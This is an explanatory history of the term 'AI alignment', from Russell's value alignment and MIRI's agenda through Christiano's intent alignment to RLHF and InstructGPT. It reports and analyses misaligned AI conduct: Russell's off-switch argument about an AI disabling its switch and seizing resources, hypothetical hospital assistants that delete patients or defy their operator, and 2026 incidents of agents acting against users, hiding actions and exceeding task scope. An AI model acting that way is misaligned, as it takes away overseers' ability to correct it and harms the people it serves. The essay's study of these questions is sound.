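# How the meaning of "AI alignment" shifted from human values to chatbot behavior

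## Where the word came from and what Stuart Russell meant by it

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in accordance with human values, wishes or interests. Researchers took up the phrase around 2014. At the time, they worried about the damage that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, could do in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. AI companies now use the same word for training chatbots to give helpful and harmless answers. The word picked up other meanings in between, and people who argue about alignment often mean different things by it.

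The word "aligned" is ambiguous partly because it describes a relation, as "parallel" does. A claim that an AI is aligned needs to specify both what is aligned (the AI's goal, its intentions, its outputs or the consequences of running it) and what it is aligned to (such as a user's wishes, a company's rules or the good of humanity). *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of "a particular entity", which can be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By this definition, an AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with the dictator but not with humanity.

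### Friendly AI and the control problem

The subject had other names before "AI alignment". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute first planned to build a safe advanced AI itself, and later turned to the dangers of anyone building one. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2012. MIRI (2016) described itself as a Berkeley nonprofit doing basic research on smarter-than-human AI.

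In 2001, Yudkowsky called the subject "Friendly AI" and defined it as the study of how to produce "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. This definition is about actions and doesn't specify how to produce them. Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as the goal, which means roughly that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those improved wishes agree.

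In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of "the control problem". The term covered ways of shaping an AI's goals and ways of limiting what it can do regardless of its goals, such as "boxing" it (cutting it off from the outside world).

### Better at deciding, and better decisions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's best-known textbook, came to the subject from mainstream AI. In November 2014 the online magazine Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the fear of an AI takeover a religious story told in technical terms (Lanier, 2014). Russell was one of those who replied. He wrote that the concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not consciousness or malice. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* later quoted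 the passage. Quality here means expected utility, and a human designer writes the utility function. If that function differs from what people value, a system that is better at maximizing it gets further from what they want.

Russell gave a mathematical reason to expect bad results, not just imperfect ones. Suppose a system optimizes over $n$ variables, but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, with $k < n$. The solution will often push the other $n - k$ variables to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalize extreme values and they usually bring some small gain. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution appalling. Russell added that a capable system will tend to keep itself switched on and acquire more resources, because both help with almost any task. He wanted the field to aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" rather than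 pure intelligence, and he called the obstacle the value alignment problem.

In a second essay for Edge, in 2015, Russell put the point more sharply, writing that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions." His example was the paperclip machine, a thought experiment already familiar from Bostrom. A machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips might invent astonishing technology to turn all the matter it can reach into paperclips. It would pursue its goal flawlessly, but Russell called its decisions "just plain dumb". AI researchers had inherited from economics and operations research the habit of leaving the choice of utility function to others. Russell thought this was a poor excuse, since nobody would accept it from a person.

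Value alignment, in Russell's sense, means aligning a machine's objective with human values. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, reports Russell's answer to the common question of whose values the machines will get. The answer comes from Russell's 2019 book, which uses "value" as economists do, for how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", rather than for a moral code. Russell wanted machines that "give me the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race", and he conceded that "preferences" would have been the better word.

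### Learning the objective instead of writing it down

If nobody can write down the right objective, a machine might learn it through inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that scores well on a given reward function, whereas the inverse version looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior. In Russell's 2015 example, a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, while a robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable in all of them.

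*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning as a route to value alignment. The first is easy to fix. A robot that adopted its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself, so its fixed objective should instead be to maximize reward for the human. The second is more fundamental. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person being watched is doing the task as efficiently as possible, but someone who makes coffee that way is a bad teacher, because good teaching means slowing down, explaining, and pointing out where the spare pot is.

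Their remedy makes the human a player in a game. Formally, a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions. $R$ is the reward function, and its parameter $\theta$, a member of the set $\Theta$, represents what the human wants. $P_0$ is a probability distribution over starting states and values of $\theta$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. At the start, a state and a $\theta$ are drawn from $P_0$, and only the human sees $\theta$. Then at each step both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same score, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Because they share the score, the human has a reason to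 teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules require neither.

In an example from the paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1 - \theta$. The human goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.51, a very slight preference for paperclips, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that $\theta$ is above one half, 0.75 on average, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, losing 0.02 on the first move, and the robot infers near indifference, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.92 to 51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general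 result that behavior that is optimal for a person acting alone is not optimal when a machine is learning from that person.

They saw the same effect in a simulated navigation task on a grid with more than one area of high reward. The robot learned little from an expert's demonstration beyond where the highest reward was. It estimated the whole reward map better after a demonstration designed to teach, which visited both high points.

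Games in which two players each hold private information are generally very hard to solve. Here the only private information is $\theta$, and the paper shows that the problem reduces to a single decision-maker acting under uncertainty. The robot needs to track only the current state and its own probabilities for $\theta$. Solving this reduced problem was still too slow for anything but toy cases. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. They could then solve larger problems, in which the human still taught and the robot still benefited.

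The scheme appealed to Russell because of how uncertainty affects the robot's behavior. Russell's talk *AI: The Story So Far* uses an off-switch as an example. A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its switch, since it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. If the robot is instead unsure of the human's objective, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the human reaching for it is evidence that switching off serves that objective better. The argument depends on the human choosing well, and the robot's reason to leave the switch alone weakens as it becomes more certain of the objective.

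The formal definition also rests on a larger assumption, that the whole problem is finding out what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this explicit. In economics, an employee's interests diverge from the employer's because employees have desires of their own. In AI, they write, misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry", because anyone who could describe the correct reward function could simply program it in.

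The early work also left it partly unsettled what AI should be aligned to, and there was a gap from the start between pleasing a user and benefiting humanity. Russell's essays speak of the values of the human race, but the game has only one human in it. Malik and colleagues write of the "human user's objectives", and the 2016 paper leaves a robot serving several people with competing objectives as an interesting extension. Russell did propose a way to handle many people, which was to learn a separate model of each person's preferences and trade them off, for instance by maximizing their sum.

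### MIRI drops "value"

MIRI announced its research program in December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the agenda itself, by Soares and Fallenstein, calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The agenda covers Russell's question of how to specify beneficial goals, but much of it is about reliability, or whether anyone can build an agent that dependably pursues whatever goals it is given. It also covers how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. Going by the table of contents, reliability takes up about six pages and learning values about one. MIRI did not share the assumption that a correct objective, once found, could simply be programmed in.

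According to Rob Bensinger, who handled much of MIRI's public writing, the institute left "value" out of the phrase mainly so that people would not mistake the problem of learning values for the whole of alignment. He also found "value alignment" confusing because it suggests that humans and machines both have values and that the task is to bring the two sets together. Yudkowsky had also long used "values" only for humanity's true preferences.

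According to Bensinger, Russell and MIRI had always understood "Friendly AI" differently. Russell thought it meant giving an AI good goals that defer to people, while MIRI included any way of getting good behavior, such as boxing the AI or limiting its capabilities. Russell's public statements at the time fit this account. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015), a notice of his lecture in Cambridge, lists containment and value alignment as separate research problems.

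MIRI's usage then changed. In July 2016, *New paper* (2016) announced an agenda for ensuring that the behavior of learning systems is "aligned with the interests of the operators". Behavior had replaced goals, and the people running the system had replaced humanity. Taylor (2016), the agenda itself, divides the work into specifying the right objective and making systems that avoid large side effects even when the objective is somewhat wrong. Bensinger explains that MIRI had stopped expecting anyone to build humanity's extrapolated wishes into a first powerful AI, because progress was too fast and the methods that were succeeding produced systems too hard to analyze. The test case became the much more modest one of getting an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cell, without anything strange or disruptive happening along the way.

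The broadest definition appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *AI alignment* defines the topic as how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The forum LessWrong now hosts a copy, Yudkowsky's *AI alignment*, and lists him first among its editors. An early version of the page still offered "value alignment theory" as a name, but already defined it by outcomes. The final text uses Russell's phrase more narrowly, for the "primary subproblem" of matching an AI's preferences to human ones. The word "alignment" draws on the image of pointing a rocket in a direction once it is built. On this account, "control problem" sounds like wrestling with a rocket already aimed the wrong way, and "AI safety" sounds like an optional extra, whereas keeping a bridge up is part of designing it.

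This is outcome alignment. The word "alignment" implies a relation between two things, which this definition barely keeps. It requires everything that follows from running the AI to be "good", a word the page describes as a placeholder for ideas still under debate. The term also covers forecasts of how fast an AI might gain in capability. Paul Christiano, who later proposed the narrower intent alignment, thought this definition was far too broad to be useful.

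### Who coined it

Arbital credits Russell with the term "value alignment problem". Bensinger recalls that in 2014 Russell and MIRI were both looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI" and both disliked "the control problem", and that Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation. Bensinger advised treating his fuller history with caution. He had shown it to Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda, who said after skimming it that it did not quite match his own memories but was maybe better than nothing. Soares was commenting on the whole history and did not single out the account of how the term was coined.

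However, someone who co-hosted an event with Russell says they asked him there whether he had coined the name, and he said he had not.

davidad, in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces the word through print instead: from Russell's reply to Lanier, to Bensinger, to Yudkowsky in 2015, to Christiano in 2016. The dates are tight. By Bensinger's check of old drafts, MIRI's agenda still had "Friendly AI" on October 23, 2014 and had "aligned AI" by November 20. Edge dates Lanier's talk to November 14, and a reader remarked at the time that Russell's reply went up well after the others. That leaves a few days at most for MIRI to have taken the word from the essay, which makes a conversation the likelier route. But MIRI's drafts had used "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" even earlier, so the word may have been in the air on both sides.

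The phrase is older than all of them. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, used it for the problem of a user and a technological agent having different "value structures". Few people cited the paper, and it is unknown whether Russell had read it. The earlier use makes his denial easier to reconcile with Bensinger's memory, since Russell could have suggested the name without having invented it.

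As davidad points out, Russell later moved from "alignment" to "provably beneficial AI" and then to "the problem of control", which is close to the name that he and MIRI had reportedly both disliked. Nearly everyone who says "AI alignment" today got the term at least partly through MIRI.

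## Paul Christiano's narrower meaning

Paul Christiano was working on alignment at OpenAI when he proposed a much narrower definition than MIRI's. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, published in April 2018, he wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Researchers would solve the alignment problem, in this sense, by building powerful AI that meets this condition. This is intent alignment, though Christiano did not yet call it that.

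Christiano had earlier called his subject "AI control", after Bostrom, and had reserved "the alignment problem" for building AI that shares human values. Around 2017 Rob Bensinger started an email thread among a dozen people who used these terms, and suggested replacing Bostrom's "control problem" with "AI alignment". Bensinger later explained that he meant only the problem between people and their AI, not the problems people have with each other. Christiano went along with the group. His early use of the phrase was loose. In *AI alignment topics*, a 2017 list of research he hoped to fund, he took it to mean building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests".

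The 2018 definition is stricter and excludes boxing, for example, because a box limits what an AI can do without changing what it is trying to do. Christiano had no strong view on whether this problem should be called "alignment". He only wanted it to have its own name, to distinguish it from problems such as "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy".

### Motivation and competence

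Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what another person wants. Calling the assistant aligned describes their motives, not their knowledge or ability, so learning more would make them more useful without making them more aligned.

Christiano lists several mistakes that an aligned AI can still make. It can misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment. It can know too little about the world to foresee a bad side effect, or foresee the side effect without realizing that H would mind. It can also try to build another aligned AI and accidentally build an unaligned one.

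That last mistake could be catastrophic. Christiano discussed this with Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor whose questions had prompted the post. Christiano accepted that an aligned AI could in principle kill everyone by mistake, and he thought any sensible definition would allow for this. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone would not count as aligned, because the secrecy shows that it knows people don't want to die.

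Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, called this the motivation-competence decomposition. He contrasted it with the more usual approach of defining the behavior people want and then optimizing for it. Under that approach, a slightly wrong definition can lead to terrible results, as in Russell's argument about variables missing from the objective. Shah expected a well-motivated but clumsy AI to cause mostly small problems. He could also easily imagine a person who sincerely wants to help, but found it much harder to imagine one who could write down the best behavior for someone else's goals. He thought the decomposition was weaker in that nobody had formalized "motivation", whereas the older approach had the mathematics of expected utility.

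Suppose a hospital manager tells two AI assistants to cut the waiting list for knee surgery. She wants patients to have their operations sooner. The first assistant is trying to do what she wants, but it thinks she just wants a shorter list, so it deletes everyone who hasn't confirmed an appointment this month. The second understands her but is trying to make money for a private clinic, so it sends the patients there at an inflated price. Only the first assistant is intent-aligned, even though it harms patients and the second gets them treated. If the manager explains the mistake, the first assistant will put the names back, but explaining won't help with the second because it already understood her.

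Neither assistant is value-aligned in Russell's sense, at least if "objective" means the specific thing each one is working toward. The manager values neither a short list for its own sake nor the clinic's profits. An assistant can also be value-aligned without being intent-aligned. Suppose the manager wants the names deleted to impress an inspector, and the second assistant understands this but gets the patients treated anyway because that is better for them. Its objective then matches human values, even though it is defying its operator.

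Recent AI agents have given researchers real cases to sort in this way. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some of the agents tried to hide what they had done. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes another case from that year. An agent noted that an action was outside the intended scope of its task but recommended continuing, so misunderstanding the request cannot explain its recommendation.

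The distinction also affects which research looks helpful. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates harms caused by incompetence from those caused by "misdirected competence". Making a model less likely to invent facts reduces the first kind. Someone worried about an AI takeover may object to the same work, because a more competent AI with the wrong goal is more dangerous.

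### Apples and oranges

Whether the first hospital assistant counts as aligned depends on how one reads "what H wants". Philosophers distinguish a *de dicto* reading, which concerns the description, from a *de re* reading, which concerns the particular thing that fits it. Christiano's example is an AI that goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges. On the de dicto reading, the AI is trying to do what H wants, because it aims at whatever H wants and its best guess is apples. On the de re reading, it is not, because H wants oranges and the AI is trying to get apples.

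Christiano chose the de dicto reading. He thought the de re reading was defensible, but it would count every mistake about H's tastes, and every moral or psychological error, as a failure of alignment. He considered many of those problems much less urgent than getting the motive right, and he expected them to need completely different techniques.

The de dicto reading still gives the AI a reason to learn what H wants. An aligned AI would decide whether to ask about the fruit by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It might misjudge this too and fail to ask when it should. Shah later noticed that this resembles Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, in which the robot assigns probabilities to what the human might want and gathers evidence. He hoped that intent alignment could produce the same good behavior without the game's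 assumption that the human has a fixed, known reward function.

It is harder to say how wrong an AI can be about what a user wants and still count as trying to do it. Wei Dai raised this question before Christiano wrote the post. A later reviewer, using the example of inverse reinforcement learning, asked whether a system that infers a completely wrong reward function because it makes bad assumptions about human behavior is mistaken about what the user wants or just optimizing something unrelated. The reviewer suspected that the answer depends as much on how people interpret the algorithm as on the algorithm itself.

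Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise" and expected it to become more precise with progress on the problem. He rejected one simple definition of "trying", which equates a system's motives with the objective its training optimized. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but most people are not trying to maximize their number of descendants. He considered "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and later said he meant some hard-to-define idealization of H's wishes.

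Großmann points out that an intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone settles which of these counts beforehand, people can reconstruct the intention afterward and call almost any harm "unintended". Großmann concludes that a bad outcome alone cannot show that a system was misaligned. By that reasoning, the hospital's deleted names alone don't show misalignment.

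### Whose intent, and whether it is good

The definition leaves open who the operator is. Christiano had changed the wording by late 2022, when he described his work in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* as building AI systems that are trying to do what their "designer" wants. A company that designs an AI and a customer who uses it can want different things. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats this as a separate source of misalignment. He borrows the term "principals" from economics for the people on whose behalf an AI acts, and he includes people who are merely affected by it. A system can operate openly and perform almost perfectly while still serving one group of principals at the expense of another.

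The definition also doesn't require the operator's wishes to be good. Christiano expected that solving the technical problem would let developers choose how their systems behave, while customers would pick among the products and governments would set limits. Wei Dai replied that this might not work if only a few companies could afford to train competitive systems, because intent alignment could then concentrate power to an unprecedented degree. Speaking for an imagined critic, he asked why researchers shouldn't work instead on AI that directly serves humanity's overall values.

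Christiano doubted that anyone could build a technique that worked for humanity's values but not for those of a smaller group. Dai thought it was possible, because moral progress might depend on a large and varied population whose members have roughly equal power. A method for working out what people would want on reflection could then work for humanity but not for a small group, whose improved wishes might not be well defined. Neither had evidence that would settle this, but the disagreement affects whether intent alignment is a neutral first step. If Christiano is right, any method that works for humanity can also be used to serve a small group, and the safeguards have to come from institutions.

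### Wei Dai's objection

Dai had a more basic complaint about the division between motivation and competence. He found it useful, but he didn't think all the urgent work was on motivation. A well-meaning AI could still damage human values. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or invent pleasures as hard to resist as the worst addictions. It might also try to help with a philosophical question and produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Under Christiano's definition these are failures of competence, and Dai worried that readers would think they were less important.

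Christiano conceded that using a definition to set research priorities is bad practice, and said he shouldn't have written that the excluded problems were less urgent. On reflection, though, he left that sentence in the post because he believed it. He explained that the narrow definition picks out one high-priority problem and isn't meant to cover all of them.

Christiano based his case for urgency on a rough calculation. He put the chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 "subjective years" at more than one in three, and guessed that misalignment would destroy about 20% of the future's value in those cases, an expected loss of roughly 0.3% a year. He guessed that work on how human values change might be ten times less cost-effective. Dai considered the two risks comparable, and counted about 20 people working full-time on AI motivation and none on the corruption of values. He added that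 even a risk one-tenth the size would deserve two people. Christiano was happy with a ratio of ten to one, so both wanted more people working on the corruption of values.

Dai also objected to Christiano's use of the word. He argued that MIRI had used "AI alignment" broadly before Christiano narrowed it, and that more people had learned the term from MIRI. Anyone who read that Christiano's approach might achieve "alignment" could therefore think it was meant to solve many more problems than it was. Christiano replied that MIRI's 2014 agenda referred to systems that pursue beneficial goals, which he considered basically his own meaning, and that nearly all of MIRI's work fit the narrow sense. Arbital defined the term by good outcomes, which seemed to him to include even physics research if it helped an AI avoid an accident.

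Dai suggested keeping "alignment" for the broad field and calling the narrow problem "AI motivation". Christiano preferred "beneficial AI" for the field and "alignment" for the narrow problem. Dai said he would accept that if everyone could agree to switch, but they never did.

Christiano instead added an adjective, using the term "intent alignment" in *AI alignment landscape*, a talk he posted in October 2019. He listed it alongside competence and coping with AI's impacts as parts of making AI go well. He was still using the term in a December 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, where he said the non-alignment risk that scared him most was how human values might develop, a concern close to Dai's.

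Some later explanations of the phrase drop the word "trying" from Christiano's definition. *Aligning Massive Models* (Steinhardt, 2023) credits him with the phrase but explains it as getting a system to "conform to the intended goals of the designer". In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), the machine learning researcher David Krueger explains it as the AI behaving as intended. The hospital assistant that deleted the names would not count as aligned under either version.

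### Krueger's three uses, and Roko's two words

In February 2023, Krueger distinguished three uses of "AI alignment": getting AI systems to do what we want, getting them to *try* to do what we want (intent alignment), and as a new name for AI existential safety and the community working on it. AI existential safety is work to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Krueger wanted to keep the term for the second use. He thought the first was too broad, since most AI researchers could say they were already working on it, and that the third suggested intent alignment was the only way to achieve existential safety.

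Krueger gave several reasons to distinguish intent alignment from existential safety. A moderate improvement in intent alignment might mainly speed up AI's spread by making it more attractive to buy. Even perfect intent alignment might end badly. He wrote that if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, "the world might end by noon". Governance and coordination between countries or companies can also reduce existential risk, and so can technical work on checking whether a system is aligned. Dai agreed that people were confusing the terms but wanted instead to return "alignment" to its original broad meaning.

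Later in 2023 Roko, a LessWrong writer, proposed replacing the word "alignment" with two new ones. "Aimability" is getting an AI to do what its creator or user intends, whether that is good or bad. "Goalcraft" is choosing goals for AI that would lead to the best outcomes. Roko had polled people on Twitter and found them split roughly evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant. He thought almost all technical alignment work was about aimability, where researchers can improve a measurable score and publish a paper. Goalcraft had no name, and he feared it would be left to whoever cared least about getting it right. His model for goalcraft was Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

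Aimability differs from intent alignment because an aimable AI has to succeed, not just try. Roko's scheme also assumes that making an AI aimable is largely independent of choosing its goals, as designing a car's engine is independent of deciding where to drive. Christiano's definition doesn't fit that assumption well. He left the AI much of the work of figuring out what H wants, and he counted clarifying "what H wants" as part of the alignment problem, because nobody can build an AI that aims at H's wishes without some account of what they are.

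## How training chatbots came to be called alignment

In 2018, the same year that Christiano defined alignment by what an AI is trying to do, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defined it by how an AI behaves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) posed "the agent alignment problem" of how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". An agent that tries to help but fails doesn't meet this standard. Five years later, David Krueger wanted to keep the word "alignment" for Christiano's sense.

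Leike and colleagues proposed reward modeling as a solution. A user gives feedback on an agent's behavior, a reward model learns from the feedback to predict what the user will approve of, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. This works only if a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and if judging a result is easier than producing it. They wanted a method that would scale to superhuman agents. They set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should serve and considered one agent with one user. They also applied the word to ordinary software, calling the automatic scores that researchers use to grade translation software "misaligned" objectives because software that optimizes such a score directly produces degenerate translations.

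*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), also from DeepMind, called this the "behaviour alignment problem" and replaced "the user's intentions" with "what a human wants". Kenton and colleagues treated Christiano's split between intent and competence as one way of dividing up the problem, but thought starting from intent would be difficult in practice because behavior is much easier to observe. Nobody knew whether systems at the time had intentions at all, or whether to trust a system's answer about what it was trying to do.

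Kenton and colleagues also wrote about a different kind of system, the "language agent", which only produces text. Most earlier work had imagined a "delegate agent", such as a cleaning robot, that acts in the physical world on someone's behalf. Kenton and colleagues rejected some researchers' assumption that language agents could do little harm, and listed harmful content, deception and manipulation among the possible results of a designer's mistake. They left out deliberate misuse and job losses, which they considered important but separate problems.

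This is behavioral alignment, in which a model's outputs match what its developers, users or raters want.

### A model that continued the worksheet

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, made the problem practical. It was a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict the next piece of text, mostly from the internet. It could do many tasks, but it treated a request as text to continue. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). When they asked GPT-3 in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it responded with three more story assignments, as if continuing a worksheet. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. They had picked these prompts to show this behavior, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half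 the time.

GPT-3 could often follow instructions if given the right prompt. Two members of the team each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would get it to do so, and the best text they found made its answers considerably better. Most customers wouldn't search for such text. Ouyang and colleagues called the training objective itself "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a webpage is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. This is close to Russell's complaint about objectives that differ from what people value, although the people here were a software company's customers.

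### How InstructGPT worked

Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained on human ratings, scores highly. Christiano and others had developed the technique in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI's alignment team applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Christiano and Jan Leike, the lead author of the DeepMind proposal, were both co-authors, so the term "alignment" and RLHF came to InstructGPT together.

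The team first hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, which came from the contractors themselves or from customers. It then trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

Next came ranking. The contractors saw between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and put them in order of preference. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so nine outputs give 36 comparisons. A separate reward model learned to predict which output in each pair the contractors preferred, by minimizing

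$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, or adjustable numbers. The contractor preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $E$ is an average over the comparisons. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 88%. The loss falls as the reward model gives higher probability to the contractors' actual choices.

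Finally, the team optimized the language model against the reward model. The model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to increase

$$E\left[r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right].$$

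The term with $\beta$ penalizes the model for moving away from how it responded after the demonstration stage. $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model from the demonstration stage gives it. If a response has become twice as likely, the penalty is about $0.69\beta$. The reward model only approximates what the contractors like, so a language model that optimized it too hard could find responses that score well but that no contractor would choose.

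The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, with $x$ now standing for a passage from GPT-3's original training data. The team added it because RLHF had made the model do worse on some standard tests of reading and translation. They called this drop in performance an "alignment tax", and the extra term removed most of it.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, $\theta$ represented what a person wants, and the robot's uncertainty about $\theta$ gave it a reason to learn more. In InstructGPT, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a network that predicts contractors' rankings. Training pushes the model toward responses that this network scores highly, and nothing in the formula gives the model a reason to check the score or ask a question.

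### What the contractors preferred

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, which also had 175 billion parameters, about 85% of the time. When GPT-3 got a helpful introductory prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than building larger models. This gave companies a commercial reason to do the kind of training that the paper called alignment.

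These figures come mostly from the contractors whose preferences had shaped the model. The team therefore hired other contractors who had produced no training data, and this second group preferred InstructGPT about as often. But neither group had written the customers' prompts, so both had to guess what each customer wanted.

The other results were mixed. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should stick to the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when instructed to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to produce toxic text. That last result is a success if alignment means doing what the user asks, but Ouyang and colleagues thought that following harmful instructions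 was perhaps the model's greatest limitation. They had told contractors to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, since "this is what we really care about".

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, acknowledges that the model learned the preferences of particular groups rather than "human values" in any broad sense. The contractors who rated its answers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled the hard cases. Customers supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group toward the company's networks. The paper adds that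 no process could align a system to everyone's preferences at once.

In a footnote to the paper, the OpenAI team conceded that companies already commonly fine-tuned models on human data. They wrote that other companies did this to get good performance on a specific use, while OpenAI wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. The team saw RLHF as a building block for aligning superhuman systems, but acknowledged that working on current models did not involve the problems that only superhuman systems would pose. So the same training could be alignment research at one company and product development at another, depending on why people did it, and that distinction is hard to maintain once the method works and everyone adopts it.

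### Helpful, honest and harmless

Ouyang and colleagues called the definition of alignment "a vague and confusing topic" and adapted their working criteria from a paper that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had published three months earlier. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". The researchers chose these words partly because they are easy to remember.

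For Askell and colleagues, a helpful assistant attempts the task efficiently, asks for missing details and redirects badly conceived requests. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and is open about what it can and can't do. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. They admitted that these definitions are somewhat subjective, and said that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

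An appendix connects the slogan to an older idea of alignment, the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way. An agent that wants only to see another's desires satisfied is maximally aligned with them, even if it is mistaken about what those desires are. This is close to Christiano's position. The appendix then argues that an assistant that is *always* helpful, honest and harmless toward a group will probably be highly aligned with that group in this deeper sense. The argument depends heavily on "always", which tests can't confirm because they cover only some situations.

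The appendix also discusses conflicts between people. If one person wants help building a bomb to use on another, no assistant can be fully aligned with both. Askell and colleagues considered adding a fourth word, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to correction and carries out instructions as people meant them. They left the word out of the final list, although the quality it described had been central to MIRI's 2014 agenda.

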